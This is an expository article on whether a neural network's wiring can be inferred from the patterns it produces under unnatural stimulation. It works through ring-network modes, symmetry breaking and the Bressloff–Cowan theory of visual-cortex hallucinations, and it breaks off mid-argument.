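# Inferring a neural network's architecture from the patterns it produces under unnatural stimulation

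## What does it mean to infer a network's structure from unnatural activity?

A biological or artificial neural network can produce regular patterns when it is stimulated in a way that never occurs in its normal operation. The best-known examples are the tunnels, spirals, honeycombs and cobwebs that many people see after taking LSD, cannabis or mescaline, in front of a bright flickering light, or while falling asleep. Heinrich Klüver sorted these figures in 1928 into four classes called form constants. In *What Geometric Visual Hallucinations Tell Us about the Visual Cortex*, Bressloff, Cowan and colleagues (2002) explained them by the wiring of the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes.

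Artificial networks also produce recurring patterns under unusual stimulation, and the same reasoning might reveal something about how they are built. Whether it can recover the symmetry, spatial scale, layout or individual weights of the connections depends on assumptions that are easy to leave unstated. Driven activity is a network's response to strong stimulation that would not occur in normal use. The stimulus is usually an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike those that training or evolution prepared the network to handle.

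### Architecture and weights

An artificial neural network consists of units, each of which holds one number, its activation. A unit computes its activation by multiplying the activations of the units that feed it by numbers called weights, adding the results, and passing the sum through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input from the one before. According to *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), the first layer of an image classifier may respond to edges and corners, intermediate layers to shapes such as a door or a leaf, and the last few to whole buildings or trees. A training algorithm sets the weights by running the network on a very large number of examples and adjusting each weight a little at a time to reduce the error.

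A convolutional network, a standard design for images, applies the same small grids of weights, called filters, at every position in the image. A filter that responds to a vertical edge in the top left corner therefore responds equally to the same edge at the bottom right. Each layer has many filters, and each produces its own map of responses, called a channel.

A transformer, the design behind current language models, works on a sequence of tokens, which are fragments of text or patches of an image. Each token has a list of numbers, and attention layers mix these lists between tokens in proportions that the network computes for each input. The network uses the same weights for this computation at every position, so by default, reordering the tokens would only reorder the outputs. Order matters because designers add information about position and, in most language models, block the flow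 of information from later tokens to earlier ones.

A network's architecture is its fixed plan. It specifies which units can connect, which weights are shared, and how the layers are arranged. Connectivity is a wider term that covers which units are connected and how strongly, including the weights that training has set. In a convolutional network with three-by-three filters, the filter size and the reuse of each filter across the image are part of the architecture, while the nine weights in each filter come from training.

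The distinction matters because the same regularity can come from the architecture or from training. Xie and Smidt (2024), in *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets*, note that ordinary networks have to learn a symmetry from training, for instance on transformed copies of the data, whereas some designs have it built in. A network without shared weights can therefore learn nearly the same weights everywhere. A pattern can reveal a symmetry in the connectivity, but it takes further argument to show that the architecture imposes that symmetry.

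### The forward and the inverse problem

The forward problem is to calculate which patterns a known wiring will produce, and the inverse problem is to work back from a pattern to the wiring. In *Revealing Networks from Dynamics*, a review that ranges from gene regulation to power grids, Timme and Casadiego (2014) observe that the vast majority of research on network dynamics has addressed the forward problem. The cortical theory of hallucinations also addressed the forward problem. Bressloff and colleagues began with anatomical evidence about the connections of visual cortex, built a model with the corresponding symmetries, and derived the patterns from it.

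Inverse problems for neural systems can be solved when the investigator knows enough beforehand. In *Estimating neural connection strengths from firing intervals*, Kristoffersen, Nielsen and Solem (2024) recover the connection strengths of a model network from the times at which its neurons fire, and the last step of their procedure only requires solving a set of linear equations. But they take the external inputs and the initial state as given, and they assume that each neuron responds in an all-or-nothing way. *Online estimation of Hilbert-Schmidt operators and application to kernel reconstruction* (2022) addresses the same problem for a neural field, which models cortex as a continuous sheet whose points excite and inhibit one another. The aim is to reconstruct the connection strength between every two locations from measurements of the activity.

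Such methods combine a network's responses to many signals. Timme and Casadiego explain that each response to a known driving signal restricts the possible wiring, and that enough different signals may determine it. *Does the brain behave like a (complex) network?* (2024) reports that constant driving is enough to recover the connectivity of strongly connected networks, and to some extent that of sparse ones. A single pattern of activity in a network of eight units supplies only eight numbers from which to infer 64 possible weights, counting each unit's weight on itself.

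When there are fewer constraints than unknowns, several wirings fit the data. *A Mathematical Framework for EEG Functional Connectivity* (2026) proves a version of this for EEG, the recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. If two brain states differ in their internal connectivity but give the same value at the electrodes, that value cannot distinguish them. A reconstruction algorithm will still return a single answer, but the choice between the two states comes from the algorithm's assumptions rather than the recording.

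A pattern is therefore evidence for a wiring only if other plausible wirings would probably not produce it. In probability terms, observing a pattern multiplies the odds of wiring A against wiring B by the probability of the pattern under A divided by its probability under B. A successful forward calculation gives only the numerator. If B is equally likely to produce the pattern, the odds don't change, however closely A's predicted pattern matches the observed one.

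Bressloff and colleagues mention a case of this in their own theory. They modelled cortex with short-range excitation and longer-range inhibition, but note that models with separate excitatory and inhibitory populations can give similar results with the two ranges reversed. Seeing stripes therefore does little to favour one arrangement over the other. There are also a great many alternatives to consider. *Neural Field Equations with random data* (2025), which aims to bring both problems into a probabilistic framework of this kind, includes a forward example with 39,459 random parameters, all but three of which describe the connections.

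### How experimenters drive artificial networks

Researchers use three kinds of unnatural stimulation. A feature visualization is an image optimized to activate a chosen part of a network as strongly as possible. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that alters the network's answer, and a universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that does this on most images. A degenerate input has almost no content, like a blank image or one token repeated many times.

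Feature visualizations and adversarial perturbations can be produced by the same procedure. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, describe starting from a random image and changing it step by step to raise the activation of one unit. Without further constraints, this often produces high-frequency noise that no person would recognize but that the network classifies as, say, a bell pepper. Starting instead from a photograph of a school bus can produce an almost unchanged image that the network labels an ostrich. Degenerate inputs involve no search, so any structure in the network's response to them can't come from one.

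### Why shift-invariant connections have waves as their modes

Here, a symmetry is a transformation that leaves the pattern of connections unchanged. The simplest example is a ring of n units in which the weight from one unit to another depends only on how many places apart they are. Moving every unit one place around the ring leaves the wiring the same. The matrix of these weights is *circulant*, meaning that each column is the previous one moved down by one place. *Discovering Transforms* (Bamieh, 2018) shows that a matrix is circulant exactly when it commutes with the shift, so that shifting the activity and then applying the weights gives the same result as applying the weights first. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) defines convolution as the linear operation that has this property.

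A mode is a pattern that a linear system scales without changing its shape. To find the modes of the ring, Bamieh begins with those of the shift. Suppose moving a pattern one place along multiplies it by some number λ. Then each unit's value is λ times its neighbour's, and after n steps around the ring the values must return to where they started, so λⁿ = 1. This equation has n different solutions, all complex numbers on the unit circle. The corresponding patterns are waves that fit a whole number of cycles into the ring.

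Now let w be one of these waves, S the shift and C the matrix of weights. Because C and S commute,

S(Cw) = C(Sw) = λ(Cw).

So Cw is also a mode of the shift, with the same λ. The n values of λ all differ, which means that only multiples of w share that value, and Cw must be a multiple of w. Every ring of this kind has the same waves as its modes, whatever its weights. The weights determine only how much each wave grows or shrinks. (The waves in this argument take complex values. When the weights are the same in both directions around the ring, ordinary sine and cosine waves are modes too.)

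The argument also applies to images, where the modes are stripes of every width and angle that fits. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, apply it to convolutional layers by assuming that the image wraps around, with its left edge joined to its right and its top to its bottom. Under this assumption, a layer with several channels mixes the channels but not waves of different frequencies. Many real networks pad the image with zeros instead, so the result is only approximate for them and is most accurate away from the border.

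### A ring of eight units

Take eight units in a ring. Each has a weight of 1 on itself, 0.5 on its nearest neighbours and −0.5 on its second neighbours, with no other connections. Apply the weights again and again, feeding the result of each step into the next. A wave with m cycles advances by 45° × m from one unit to the next, and Bamieh's formula for the modes of a circulant matrix gives its growth rate, here the factor by which one step multiplies it:

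growth(m) = 1 + cos(45° × m) − cos(90° × m)

Without the nearest-neighbour weights the middle term disappears.

| Cycles around the ring | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per step, all weights | 1 | 1.71 | 2 | 0.29 | −1 |
| Growth per step, no nearest-neighbour weights | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the full ring, the two-cycle wave doubles at every step. After ten steps it has grown about 1,000-fold, while the next fastest-growing wave, the one-cycle wave, has grown about 210-fold. Random initial activity contains a little of every wave, so the two-cycle pattern comes to dominate. In this linear model it would keep growing forever, but real units saturate, which limits its size.

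Removing the nearest-neighbour weights changes four of the five growth rates, but the same pattern still grows fastest, and at the same rate. Its values around the ring are 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, so each unit's two nearest neighbours are either both zero or cancel each other, and the weight on them contributes nothing to this wave. Any nearest-neighbour weight between about −0.7 and 0.7 would give the same final pattern. An observer of that pattern can therefore learn its spacing, one wave every four units, but not the sign or size of the weight within this range.

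The regular wave suggests that the connections are shift-invariant, but one picture does not prove it, because an irregular wiring can be constructed whose fastest-growing mode is the same wave. Repeating the experiment gives better evidence. In the symmetric ring, every shifted copy of the wave grows at the same rate, so where the peaks land depends on the initial noise. If the wiring favoured particular units, the peaks would land on those units every time.

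Some experiments can reveal the missing weights. Setting one unit to 1 and the rest to 0, then applying the weights once, produces the activity 1, 0.5, −0.5, 0, 0, 0, −0.5, 0.5, which is the list of weights. This works because a single active unit contains all the waves in equal amounts, and one step is too short for any of them to crowd out the others. Repeated growth loses the information because some waves do crowd out the rest.

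### Symmetric inputs and broken symmetry

Linear modes are a special case of something more general. A map f is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in a corresponding way: f(gx) = g f(x) for every transformation g in some set, such as all shifts or all rotations. Smidt, Geiger and Miller (2020), in *Finding Symmetry Breaking Order Parameters with Euclidean Neural Networks*, give a one-line proof that such a map cannot lose symmetry. If gx = x, then

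g f(x) = f(gx) = f(x),

so every transformation in the set that leaves the input unchanged also leaves the output unchanged. The proof assumes nothing about linearity, depth or training. Pierre Curie stated the idea for physics in 1894: the symmetries of the causes must reappear in the effects, though the effects may have more.

Smidt and colleagues also demonstrated the limit in practice. They trained a rotation-equivariant network to move the corners of a rectangle to form a square, which it learned quickly. A second network, trained to turn a square into a rectangle, could not learn the task however long it was trained. A square is the same along both axes, so the network could not favor either orientation of the rectangle, and its output for each corner had two equal peaks, one for each orientation. Xie and Smidt give a simpler case. The function (x² − 1)² has minima at 1 and −1, but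 a reflection-equivariant network that has to return a single point can return only their average, 0, which is not a minimum.

The principle is most useful for inference when an observation appears to violate it. If an exactly symmetric input produces a less symmetric output in a single deterministic pass, the network is not equivariant under the missing symmetry, and some part of it must treat positions or directions differently. The proof rules out every wiring that is equivariant under that symmetry, so there is no need to compare plausible ones individually.

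Yet flickering light and drugs act more or less evenly on the visual cortex and produce stripes, which are less symmetric than an even state. Instability explains how this can happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking* illustrates it with an upright stick under pressure from above. The stick stays straight under a mild force, but at a critical force the straight position becomes unstable and the stick can bend equally well in any direction. Some disturbance, however small, determines which. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking, in contrast to explicit symmetry breaking, where the governing laws favour a direction. The complete set of outcomes is still symmetric, since rotating one bent stick gives another possible bent stick.

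The eight-unit ring behaves in the same way. If every unit starts at exactly 1, the activity stays uniform for ever, as Curie's principle requires. If we add a two-cycle ripple one millionth as large, it matches the uniform background after twenty steps. A one-cycle ripple of the same initial size reaches about 4 per cent of the background in that time. For a ripple to catch up with the background, its mode must grow faster than the uniform state, and feedback must apply that growth repeatedly. Cortex has the feedback because its neurons excite and inhibit one another. In the model of Bressloff and colleagues, a drug that raises the tissue's excitability past a threshold makes the uniform state unstable.

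An ordinary image classifier has no such loop. It processes an image once, from the first layer to the last. Repeated optimization of the image supplies what is missing. Nguyen and colleagues write the basic step of feature visualization as

new image = old image + ε × gradient,

where the gradient is the change to the image that raises the chosen activation fastest and ε is a small step size. The image that comes out of one step goes into the next. Mordvintsev and colleagues describe their version of the process as a "feedback loop": a cloud that looks slightly like a bird comes to look more like one, which strengthens the network's response to birds on the following pass, until a detailed bird appears.

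The theory of the ring applies to this loop under certain conditions. Smidt and colleagues show that the gradient of an invariant function is equivariant. If the experimenter maximizes the total activation of one channel, summed over all positions, in a convolutional network whose edges wrap around, shifting the image does not change that total, so each optimization step commutes with shifts. A perfectly uniform starting image therefore stays uniform. If the image is nearly uniform and the response varies smoothly, one step multiplies each wave by its own factor (or, with several colour channels, by a small matrix that mixes them), and the fastest-growing waves emerge from the noise in the starting image. If the experimenter instead maximizes a single unit at one position, the objective singles out that position and so breaks the symmetry explicitly.

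Unlike the feedback in cortex, the feedback in an optimized image runs partly outside the network, through the experimenter's algorithm, so any constraint in that algorithm affects which patterns grow. When Mordvintsev and colleagues tried to produce a banana from random noise, the method worked poorly until they required the image to have statistics like those of natural images, with neighbouring pixels correlated. The spacing of a pattern made under such a constraint may come from the constraint as well as from the network's connections.

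## How were hallucinated patterns derived from the wiring of the visual cortex?

Drugs, flickering light, pressure on the eyeballs and some anaesthetics all produce Klüver's form constants, which suggests that their shapes depend more on the visual system than on the trigger. Some experimenters thought the patterns originated in the eye, and that lattices such as honeycombs and chequerboards might come from light falling on its web of blood vessels. Ermentrout and Cowan (1979), in *A Mathematical Theory of Visual Hallucination Patterns*, cite evidence against this. People see the patterns in total darkness, and in a 1963 experiment LSD produced hallucinations in 13 of 16 blind subjects, some of whom had no eyes, though all 16 already had spontaneous visual experiences. Ermentrout and Cowan therefore looked for the source in the cortex, and later versions of their theory place it in the primary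 visual cortex, or V1.

### From the visual field to the cortex

Neighbouring points in the visual field project to neighbouring points in V1, but not at a constant scale. Signals leave the eye through ganglion cells, which are denser near the centre of gaze than towards the edge of the retina. V1 has roughly the same number of neurons per square millimetre throughout. If every ganglion cell supplies an equal area of cortex, the centre of gaze must take up a disproportionately large share of V1.

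Bressloff, Cowan and colleagues, in *Geometric visual hallucinations, Euclidean symmetry and the functional architecture of striate cortex* (2001), the longer account of their theory, turn this into a formula. Let r be a point's distance from the centre of gaze in degrees, and θ its angle around the centre. Measurements of the human retina give a ganglion cell density proportional to 1/(w₀ + εr)², with w₀ = 0.087 and ε = 0.051. Cortical area follows this density, so cortical length follows its square root, and one degree of the visual field covers about 1/(w₀ + εr) millimetres of cortex. That is 11.5 mm at the centre of gaze and half as much 1.7 degrees away. Adding up these lengths from the centre outwards gives the distance x along the cortex:

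x = (1/ε) ln(1 + εr/w₀)

Well beyond 1.7 degrees the 1 inside the logarithm hardly matters, so x grows as ln r. The other cortical coordinate, y, is then proportional to θ. With suitable units and a suitable origin, the map is simply

x = ln r, y = θ.

This is the complex logarithm, because the logarithm of the complex number re^(iθ) is ln r + iθ. Substituting the equations of the simpler form constants gives their shapes in V1:

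| In the visual field | Equation | In V1 | Cortical shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle around the centre of gaze | r = c | x = ln c | Vertical line |
| Ray from the centre of gaze | θ = c | y = c | Horizontal line |
| Logarithmic spiral | θ = a ln r | y = ax | Oblique line with slope a |

Parallel stripes in V1 therefore appear as a tunnel of rings, a funnel of rays or a spiral, depending on their angle. When evenly spaced stripes appear as rings, each ring is wider than the one inside it by a constant factor. For the spacing that would fit 36 rays around the visual field, that factor is e^(2π/36), or about 1.19.

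The map also turns symmetry under enlargement and rotation in the image into symmetry under shifts in the cortex. Enlarging an image about the centre of gaze multiplies r by a constant, which shifts the cortical pattern along x, and rotating the image shifts the pattern along y. Lattices and cobwebs become repeating cells such as hexagons and squares. The next step is to explain why a flat sheet of neurons should produce stripes or cells.

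### Short-range excitation and longer-range inhibition

Ermentrout and Cowan modelled the cortex as a neural field with two populations, excitatory and inhibitory, spread evenly over a sheet. The strength of a connection depends only on the types of the two neurons and the distance between them. Bressloff and colleagues give a version with one population that is easier to follow. If a(p, t) is the activity at position p and time t, then

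∂a(p, t)/∂t = −a(p, t) + μ ∫ w(|p − p′|) F[a(p′, t)] dp′.

The first term on the right makes activity decay, with time measured in units of the decay time. The integral adds the influence of every point p′ on the sheet. The function F converts activity into output and levels off when activity is high. The connection weight at a given distance is w, and μ scales the total. F is zero at zero activity, so a sheet with no activity can stay inactive. The weights are positive at short distances and negative at longer ones, a profile known as a Mexican hat.

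To test whether the blank state survives a small disturbance, replace F by its slope s at zero activity. The equation is then linear and shift-invariant, so its modes are waves, for the same reason as in the ring of units. A wave with wavenumber q, which is 2π divided by its wavelength, grows or fades at the rate

growth(q) = −1 + μs W(q).

Here W(q) is the Fourier transform of the weights, which measures how strongly the connections feed a wave of that spacing back into itself. The wave grows if its rate is positive. Because the weights depend only on distance, the rate depends on the wave's spacing, not its direction.

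Suppose w is a narrow bell curve of excitation minus a bell curve of inhibition twice as wide, with equal total strength. If the narrow curve has a standard deviation of 1, then W(q) = e^(−q²/2) − e^(−2q²). Excitation and inhibition cancel for very long waves, and very short waves average out within either range. The growth rates for two levels of excitability μs are:

| Wavelength | 3 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 10 | 20 |
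|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate, μs = 2.0 | −0.78 | −0.29 | −0.06 | −0.27 | −0.74 |
| Growth rate, μs = 2.2 | −0.75 | −0.21 | +0.04 | −0.19 | −0.71 |

At the lower excitability, every disturbance fades. Raising excitability by 10 per cent makes waves with a length of about 6.5 grow, while the others in the table still fade. This is a Turing instability, in which a uniform state becomes unstable and a regular pattern with fixed spacing replaces it. Alan Turing described the mechanism in 1952 to explain how chemicals could form patterns in a developing organism.

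Ermentrout and Cowan model two populations of neurons, where the excitatory neurons excite the inhibitory ones, which inhibit them in return. They prove that the spacing is finite only if this loop is strong and far-reaching enough to outweigh the effect of the connections within each population. Many combinations of strengths and ranges satisfy this condition.

Ermentrout and Cowan attributed the increase in excitability to drugs, but the physiology was uncertain. LSD suppresses neurons in the raphe nucleus, a brainstem structure that sends inhibitory fibres to the cortex, so it would make the cortex more excitable. But other experiments had found that blocking the raphe nuclei was not enough to make people hallucinate, so Ermentrout and Cowan assumed that some other influence was also involved.

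### Stripes or cells

The growth rate determines the spacing of the waves, but waves with that spacing grow equally fast whatever their direction. Ermentrout and Cowan made the problem manageable by considering only patterns that repeat in two directions on a square, rhombic or hexagonal lattice. Bressloff and colleagues make the same restriction and acknowledge that it has no formal justification, though fluids heated from below and reacting chemicals tend to form such patterns.

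What happens next depends on how the waves compete as they grow. For two waves in different directions with amplitudes A and B, the equations just above the threshold have the form

dA/dt = A(L − gA² − hB²)
dB/dt = B(L − gB² − hA²),

where L is the initial growth rate, g measures how strongly each wave limits itself, and h how strongly it limits the other. If A grows alone, it settles where A² = L/g. A small amount of B added to this state grows at the rate L(1 − h/g). When h is larger than g, the newcomer dies out and stripes remain. When h is smaller, both waves survive and produce squares or rhombuses.

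Symmetry determines the form of these equations, while g and h depend on the details of the tissue. Ermentrout and Cowan found parameter ranges in which only stripes are stable and others in which hexagons and squares are both stable. Where both are stable, the starting state or an outside stimulus would determine which one forms. Slow changes in excitability could turn one pattern into another, which would fit reports that hallucinated figures keep changing.

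They concluded that stripes and cells together account for all four form constants. But they conceded that connections in real cortex differ greatly depending on direction, and called their analysis heuristic.

### Cells that respond to orientation

Most neurons in V1 respond best to an edge or bar at a particular orientation, and the preferred orientation changes gradually across the cortical surface. A region large enough to contain every orientation for both eyes is called a hypercolumn. Bressloff and colleagues estimate that each human hemisphere has about 1,300 hypercolumns, spaced 1.33 to 2 mm apart.

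They argue that Ermentrout and Cowan's 1979 model can't produce honeycombs, cobwebs, lattice-covered tunnels or some chequerboards because it doesn't include orientation. People's drawings show most of these figures as networks of thin lines, but the model produces only light and dark regions. The disagreement is therefore partly about what a model has to explain. A hexagonal arrangement of blobs has the layout of a honeycomb but not its edges, so it counts as one only if the edges don't matter.

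In the new model, activity depends on position p and preferred orientation φ. The weight from a cell at p′ with preference φ′ to a cell at p with preference φ has two parts:

- **Local connections** link cells within a hypercolumn. Their strength depends only on the difference φ − φ′.
- **Lateral connections** link different hypercolumns. They join only cells with the same preference, and only along the direction of that preference. Two cells that prefer horizontal edges connect if one lies to the side of the other, but not if it lies above.

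Orientations repeat after 180 degrees, so the local connections form a ring like the eight-unit one, with orientation in place of position. Its modes are again waves around the ring. In the uniform mode, all orientations are equally active, and in the one-cycle mode, a single orientation dominates.

In their 2002 paper, Bressloff and colleagues use this to sort the possible instabilities by the type of connection:

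| Local connections | Lateral connections | Activity that emerges |
|---|---|---|
| Excitatory | Excitatory | Uniform, with no preferred orientation |
| Excitatory | Mexican hat | Light and dark waves: tunnels and spirals |
| Mexican hat | Excitatory | The same orientation everywhere |
| Mexican hat | Mexican hat | Waves of oriented contours: lattices and cobwebs |

They suggest that people would perceive both cases with excitatory lateral connections as a uniform bright light. Many LSD users report a white light at the centre of the visual field that bursts into a pattern within about three seconds, which would correspond to a spread across the cortex of roughly 2.4 cm per second.

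The orientation-tuned model is therefore needed for lattices and cobwebs made of lines. For tunnels and spirals, it reduces to something very close to the 1979 model.

### Shift-twist symmetry

The lateral connections seem to destroy the rotational symmetry on which the theory depends. Two cells that prefer horizontal edges connect if they lie side by side. Rotating their positions by 30 degrees about a point, without changing their preferences, puts them on a sloping line, and cells that prefer horizontal edges do not connect in that arrangement.

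The symmetry returns if the preferences turn as well. After the same rotation, let both cells prefer edges at 30 degrees. They again lie along the direction they prefer, and the weight between them is the same as before. The connections are unchanged under the combined operation

(p, φ) → (R_θ p, φ + θ),

where R_θ rotates positions by θ, and also under shifts of position and under reflections that reverse φ. Bressloff and colleagues call this shift-twist symmetry. It consists of the familiar rigid motions of the plane (shifts, rotations and reflections) but applies them to position and orientation together.

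As a result, a mode is a wave across the cortex multiplied by a function of φ, the orientation measured relative to the direction in which the wave varies. Without lateral connections, the dominant orientation in each hypercolumn would be independent of the others. Weak lateral connections coordinate these orientations and separate two families of modes. In *even* modes, which vary as cos 2φ, the contours run alternately along the wave's stripes and at right angles to them. In *odd* modes, which vary as sin 2φ, the contours run at 45 degrees to the stripes, alternating between the two diagonals. When Bressloff and colleagues drew the resulting patterns in the visual field, only the even ones joined up into continuous contours like those that people report.

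Drawing these patterns requires a rule for orientation as well as position. An edge at angle φ_R in the visual field has the cortical angle φ = φ_R − θ, where θ is the angle of the ray from the centre of gaze to the edge. V1 therefore has to encode orientation relative to that ray. A circle around the centre of gaze is perpendicular to the ray at every point, so φ is always 90 degrees and the circle's contours lie along the vertical cortical line in the table above. Whether V1 uses this relative angle was an open question. Bressloff and colleagues expected the difference between φ and φ_R to be detectable near the horizontal midline of the visual field, but most observations came from near the vertical midline, where changes in the two angles are almost equal.

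### From modes to stable patterns

To list the patterns that can appear, Bressloff and colleagues use the *equivariant branching lemma*, a theorem about symmetric systems that become unstable. A simple case is the pattern A cos x + B cos y, the sum of two perpendicular waves of light and dark on a square lattice. Requiring certain symmetries to leave the pattern unchanged restricts A and B. A 90-degree rotation swaps the two waves, so it leaves the pattern unchanged only if A = B. Shifts along y leave it unchanged only if B = 0. Either requirement leaves one free number, the amplitude.

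The two families of patterns here are squares and stripes. By Curie's principle, a pattern that starts in one family stays in it unless something disturbs it, so the problem reduces to a single equation for a single amplitude. The equivariant branching lemma states that, barring special coincidences, a pattern with the symmetries of either family exists once the uniform state becomes unstable.

When the model includes orientation, the shift-twist symmetry changes the list of patterns. On a hexagonal lattice, the even modes give stripes and two kinds of hexagon, while the odd modes give stripes, hexagons, triangles and a pattern that Bressloff and colleagues call a patchwork quilt.

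The lemma guarantees that these solutions exist but not that they are stable. For that, Bressloff and colleagues calculate the competition coefficients g and h in the limit of weak lateral connections. For light and dark patterns on a square or rhombic lattice, h is twice g at every angle, so stripes win. For patterns of contours it depends on the angle δ between the two waves:

h/g = (4 + 2 cos 4δ)/3

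The ratio is 2 for waves at right angles, which rules out squares, and two thirds for waves at 45 degrees. It is below 1 whenever δ is between 30 and 60 degrees, so rhombic patterns are stable in that range. Waves at 45 degrees compete less because each contributes nothing to the orientations that the other activates most strongly.

On a hexagonal lattice, any two of the three waves reinforce the third if the pattern is even. Hexagons therefore appear first, and stripes replace them at higher excitability.

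Squares are unstable in Bressloff and colleagues' model, yet people report patterns that correspond to them. The model's closest match for the cobweb, for example, is an even square pattern. Bressloff and colleagues suggest that such images may be transitional. Ermentrout and Cowan's isotropic model did allow stable squares, so it fits the reported patterns better on this point, although its anatomy is less realistic. Bressloff and colleagues attribute the difference to the directional lateral connections in their own model.

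### The spacing of the patterns

People usually report 30 to 40 repetitions around the visual field. Bressloff and colleagues take the cortical length of a full circle to be 96 mm, which gives a wavelength of 2.4 mm (96/40) to 3.2 mm (96/30). They describe this as about twice the spacing of hypercolumns. Given their estimate of 1.33 to 2 mm for that spacing, the ratio could be from 1.2 to 2.4.

The model's equations give the wavelength only relative to the range of the lateral connections. Bressloff and colleagues obtain a value in the observed range by setting the unit of length to about 0.4 mm, so the model did not predict this wavelength independently. A wavelength also constrains the excitatory and inhibitory ranges in a Mexican hat only jointly, so different pairs of ranges can produce the same wavelength. In the bell-curve example above, excitation over 0.41 mm with inhibition over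 0.82 mm gives 2.67 mm, and so do ranges of 0.31 and 0.94 mm.

A pattern's spacing might reveal more about the cortex when the pattern interacts with the layout of the hypercolumns. One drawing of a marijuana hallucination shows a tunnel covered with a lattice, which does not match any of the model's basic patterns. Bressloff and colleagues produced a similar image by placing a hexagonal pattern on a square lattice with a slightly different spacing. If this explanation is right, the drawing contains information about the cortex's grid, but the evidence is a single visual resemblance.

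Other images remain unexplained. In one tunnel seen on LSD, the change of scale from centre to edge is reversed, which may involve areas beyond V1. Another image seems to combine two different spacings.

### What the rarity of hallucinations implies

Most people see no geometric patterns most of the time, even though the brain's chemistry and activity vary constantly. In *Evolutionary constraints on visual cortex architecture from the dynamics of hallucinations* (2012), Butler, Benayoun and colleagues use this stability as evidence about the wiring by asking which long-range connections would let V1 stay in its normal state without precise tuning.

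Butler and colleagues modelled V1 as a grid of small circuits, each about 0.1 mm wide and containing excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Each hypercolumn has about ten of these circuits. In real V1, the long-range connections between hypercolumns come mainly from excitatory neurons, extend about 4 mm, and branch every millimetre or so. The researchers compared this arrangement with alternatives in which inhibitory neurons also have extensive long-range connections to other inhibitory neurons.

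The Laplacian represents the spread of long-range connections. It measures how activity at a point differs from activity around it, and applying it to a wave with wavenumber q gives the same wave multiplied by −q². For long-range excitation the Laplacian has a positive sign, so it damps fine ripples most and smooths activity out, as diffusion smooths out a drop of ink. For long-range inhibition the sign is negative, so fine ripples grow fastest. In the circuit, an active inhibitory neuron silences distant inhibitory neurons, which allows the excitatory neurons near them to fire.

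The normal state becomes unstable when the ratio of the reach of these inhibitory connections to that of the excitatory ones exceeds a threshold. This threshold is usually below 1 for reasonable parameters, but extensive connections between hypercolumns would make the ratio about 1 or more. Butler and colleagues therefore conclude that such connections must be sparse. They cite a count of synapses on large basket cells, inhibitory neurons with long axons, which found few long-range inhibitory inputs compared with excitatory ones.

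The model with sparse inhibition can still produce real hallucinations if excitatory neurons connect to inhibitory neurons over a sufficiently longer range than to each other. The resulting patterns have a definite spacing. With extensive inhibition, every wavelength below some limit would be unstable, and activity would break into ever smaller clumps. The regularity of reported hallucinations therefore also favours sparse inhibition. The effect of noise favours it too, because noise produced irregular patterns in the model with extensive inhibition but did not make patterns more likely in the model with sparse inhibition.

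Unlike a successful forward calculation, this argument compares alternatives. But anatomists already knew that long-range inhibition was sparse, so the argument explains a known fact. Butler and colleagues also call the sparsity an evolutionary adaptation, but their calculation shows only that sparse inhibition has a benefit, not that evolution selected it for that benefit. They conclude that two requirements, stable vision and the normal development of the orientation map, completely constrain the basic features of the long-range wiring. That holds at most among the alternatives in their model, which leaves out connections on still longer scales.

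### What came from anatomy and what came from the patterns

Bressloff and colleagues reasoned that features common to all such hallucinations should yield information about the architecture of V1. But the most distinctive feature of their model, the directional lateral connections, came from a 1997 anatomical study of tree shrew visual cortex by Bosking and colleagues. *Statistical structure of lateral connections in the primary visual cortex*, a reanalysis of four of the original ten cases, describes the procedure. The experimenters first imaged which orientation each part of the cortex preferred, then injected a tracer at one site. Sixteen hours later they located the labelled connections in slices and used the blood vessels to align them with the orientation map. The connections mostly joined cells with similar preferences and tended to run along the preferred direction. Bressloff and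 colleagues state that they needed the twist in their symmetry to match these observations.

The anatomical rule also has exceptions. According to *Neural field model to reconcile structure with function in primary visual cortex*, studies of cats, tree shrews and monkeys have found that neurons tend to connect to others that prefer similar orientations, but inhibitory cells and neurons in the cortex's fourth layer don't show this bias. The evidence conflicts for neurons at pinwheel centres, the points around which preferred orientations rotate.

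One could not have inferred the directional connections from the patterns alone, because Ermentrout and Cowan derived tunnels and spirals without them and Bressloff and colleagues derived the same figures with them. *On the Effects on Cortical Spontaneous Activity of the Symmetries* (Veltz, Chossat and Faugeras, 2015) attributes the repeating patterns to short-range connections that are roughly equal in all directions. *Reproducing sensory induced hallucinations via neural fields* (2022) also found directional connections unnecessary in simulations of patterns induced by visual stimuli.

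The patterns provide some evidence about the map from the eye to the cortex and about V1's overall symmetry. Straight stripes of cortical activity look like rings, rays and logarithmic spirals only if the map is close to a logarithm, so seeing these figures supports the map already inferred from the retina. The variety of figures also suggests that V1 as a whole has no strongly preferred direction. Otherwise, stripes at one cortical angle should dominate, and people would mostly see rings, or rays, or one kind of spiral. Ermentrout and Cowan add that if the wiring had no rotational or reflection symmetry, only stripes would appear near the threshold, not cellular patterns such as honeycombs. Honeycombs therefore count against wiring without these symmetries, but they are compatible with both ordinary rotational symmetry and shift-twist symmetry.

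These inferences require a stimulus with no pattern of its own. *The Constitution of Visual Perceptual Units in the Functional Architecture of V1* (Sarti and Citti, 2014) used connections with similar symmetries but included only the cells that an image activated. The modes then corresponded to groups of contours in the image. The inferences also depend on the neural field account being correct. *Stroboscopically induced visual hallucinations*, a review of the field, lists that account as one of four leading explanations for hallucinations caused by flicker.

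The patterns were most informative about how strictly the lateral connections follow the preferred direction. When Bressloff and colleagues made the alignment exact and the connections inhibitory overall, odd modes grew fastest, and these do not form the continuous contours that people see. They then let the connections spread by up to an angle θ₀ on either side of the preferred direction. To a first approximation, this multiplies the advantage of the odd modes by

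sin(4θ₀)/(4θ₀).

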